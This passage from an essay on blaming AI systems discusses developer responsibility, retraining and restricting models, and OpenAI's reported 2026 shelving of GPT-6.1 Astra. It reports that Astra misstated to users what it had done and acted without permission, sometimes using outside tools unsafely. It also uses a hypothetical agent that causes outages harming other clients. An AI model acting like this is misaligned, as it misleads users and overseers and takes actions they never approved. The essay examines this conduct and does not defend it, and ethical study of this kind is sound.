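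This kind of blame doesn't depend on whether the model acted impermissibly. Suppose the benefit of faster pages justified every outage agent B caused. The hosting company would still deserve criticism if it had deliberately trained B to value stranding other clients' customers, because the training shows how little the company cares about those clients.

A careful developer is a harder case. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* notes that self-learning systems can be unpredictable, so their developers may not have known enough to be blameworthy. A model could then cause serious harm with no one to blame. Stuart and Kneer cite one reply, from Alex Leveringhaus, that the user is responsible for knowingly running a risk. That reply works only if the risk was unreasonable, since people knowingly run small risks whenever they drive. It seems more honest to accept that some harms are nobody's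 fault. The victims could still get compensation, because the law can hold a company liable without blaming it. Insisting on a culprit might hurt the victims, given what the mock jurors did.

### Retraining, restriction and GPT-6.1 Astra

Even if nobody can sensibly resent a model, an overseer can do something similar to blaming it. The overseer can judge from the model's behavior across many situations that it gives too little weight to something important, and change how people use it. The company might retrain the model, take away some of its permissions or decide not to release it. If the hosting company found that B tended to aim at outages, it could require a person's approval before B moves capacity, even if every move B had made so far was permissible. Scanlon similarly thinks people can stop trusting someone who has done nothing impermissible.

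One big difference is that this response applies to every running copy, whereas it would be unfair to punish a man for what his identical twin did. Copies of B come from the same training, so an outage caused by one is evidence about all of them, and the company would be foolish to wait for each copy to cause its own. The evidence isn't perfect, because copies with different instructions may behave differently. It also doesn't extend to A, which had different training. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) studied how humans judge other AIs for the actions of one, and found that people tend to overlook such boundaries.

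OpenAI made a decision of this kind in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, and that the company had planned to launch it in October. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two areas: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

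This resembles blame in some ways. Besides the damage the model did, the tests measured whether it told the truth about its actions and whether it treated the lack of permission as a reason to stop. Looking at these is close to what Scanlon calls critical use. A manager might refuse to promote an employee for the same two faults. But a car company also cancels a launch when it finds faulty brakes, without blaming the car.

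Blaming someone for what they did is different from predicting what they will do. If a friend has lied to you and you become certain that he will never do it again, he may still owe you an apology. But if OpenAI could retrain GPT-6.1 Astra and be certain that it would no longer deceive anyone, the earlier deceptions would give the company no reason to keep it off the market. If a model had not yet deceived anyone but was likely to, that would be a good reason not to release it. In both cases the sensible decision depends on what the model is likely to do. So the decision to shelve Astra seems to have been based on a prediction, although one that relied on how the model responds to reasons and not just on how often it causes harm.

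A company can more easily justify shelving a model if it bases the decision on a prediction of how the model will behave, because it doesn't have to establish the intention behind any particular lie or show that the model deserves to be shelved. Shelving a model merely because it is likely to do wrong isn't objectionable in the way that locking up a person for that reason would be, at least if the model has no interests that being shelved would damage.

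Blame still has a place here. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the headline of a report on the decision, makes the model sound like the only wrongdoer, but OpenAI had trained it. If OpenAI had released the model despite the test results and it had then deceived customers, those customers would have had good reason to blame OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Blaming a company after a harmful release does little for the people already harmed, so Jackson has a point even if OpenAI's attitudes are as good as this decision suggests.
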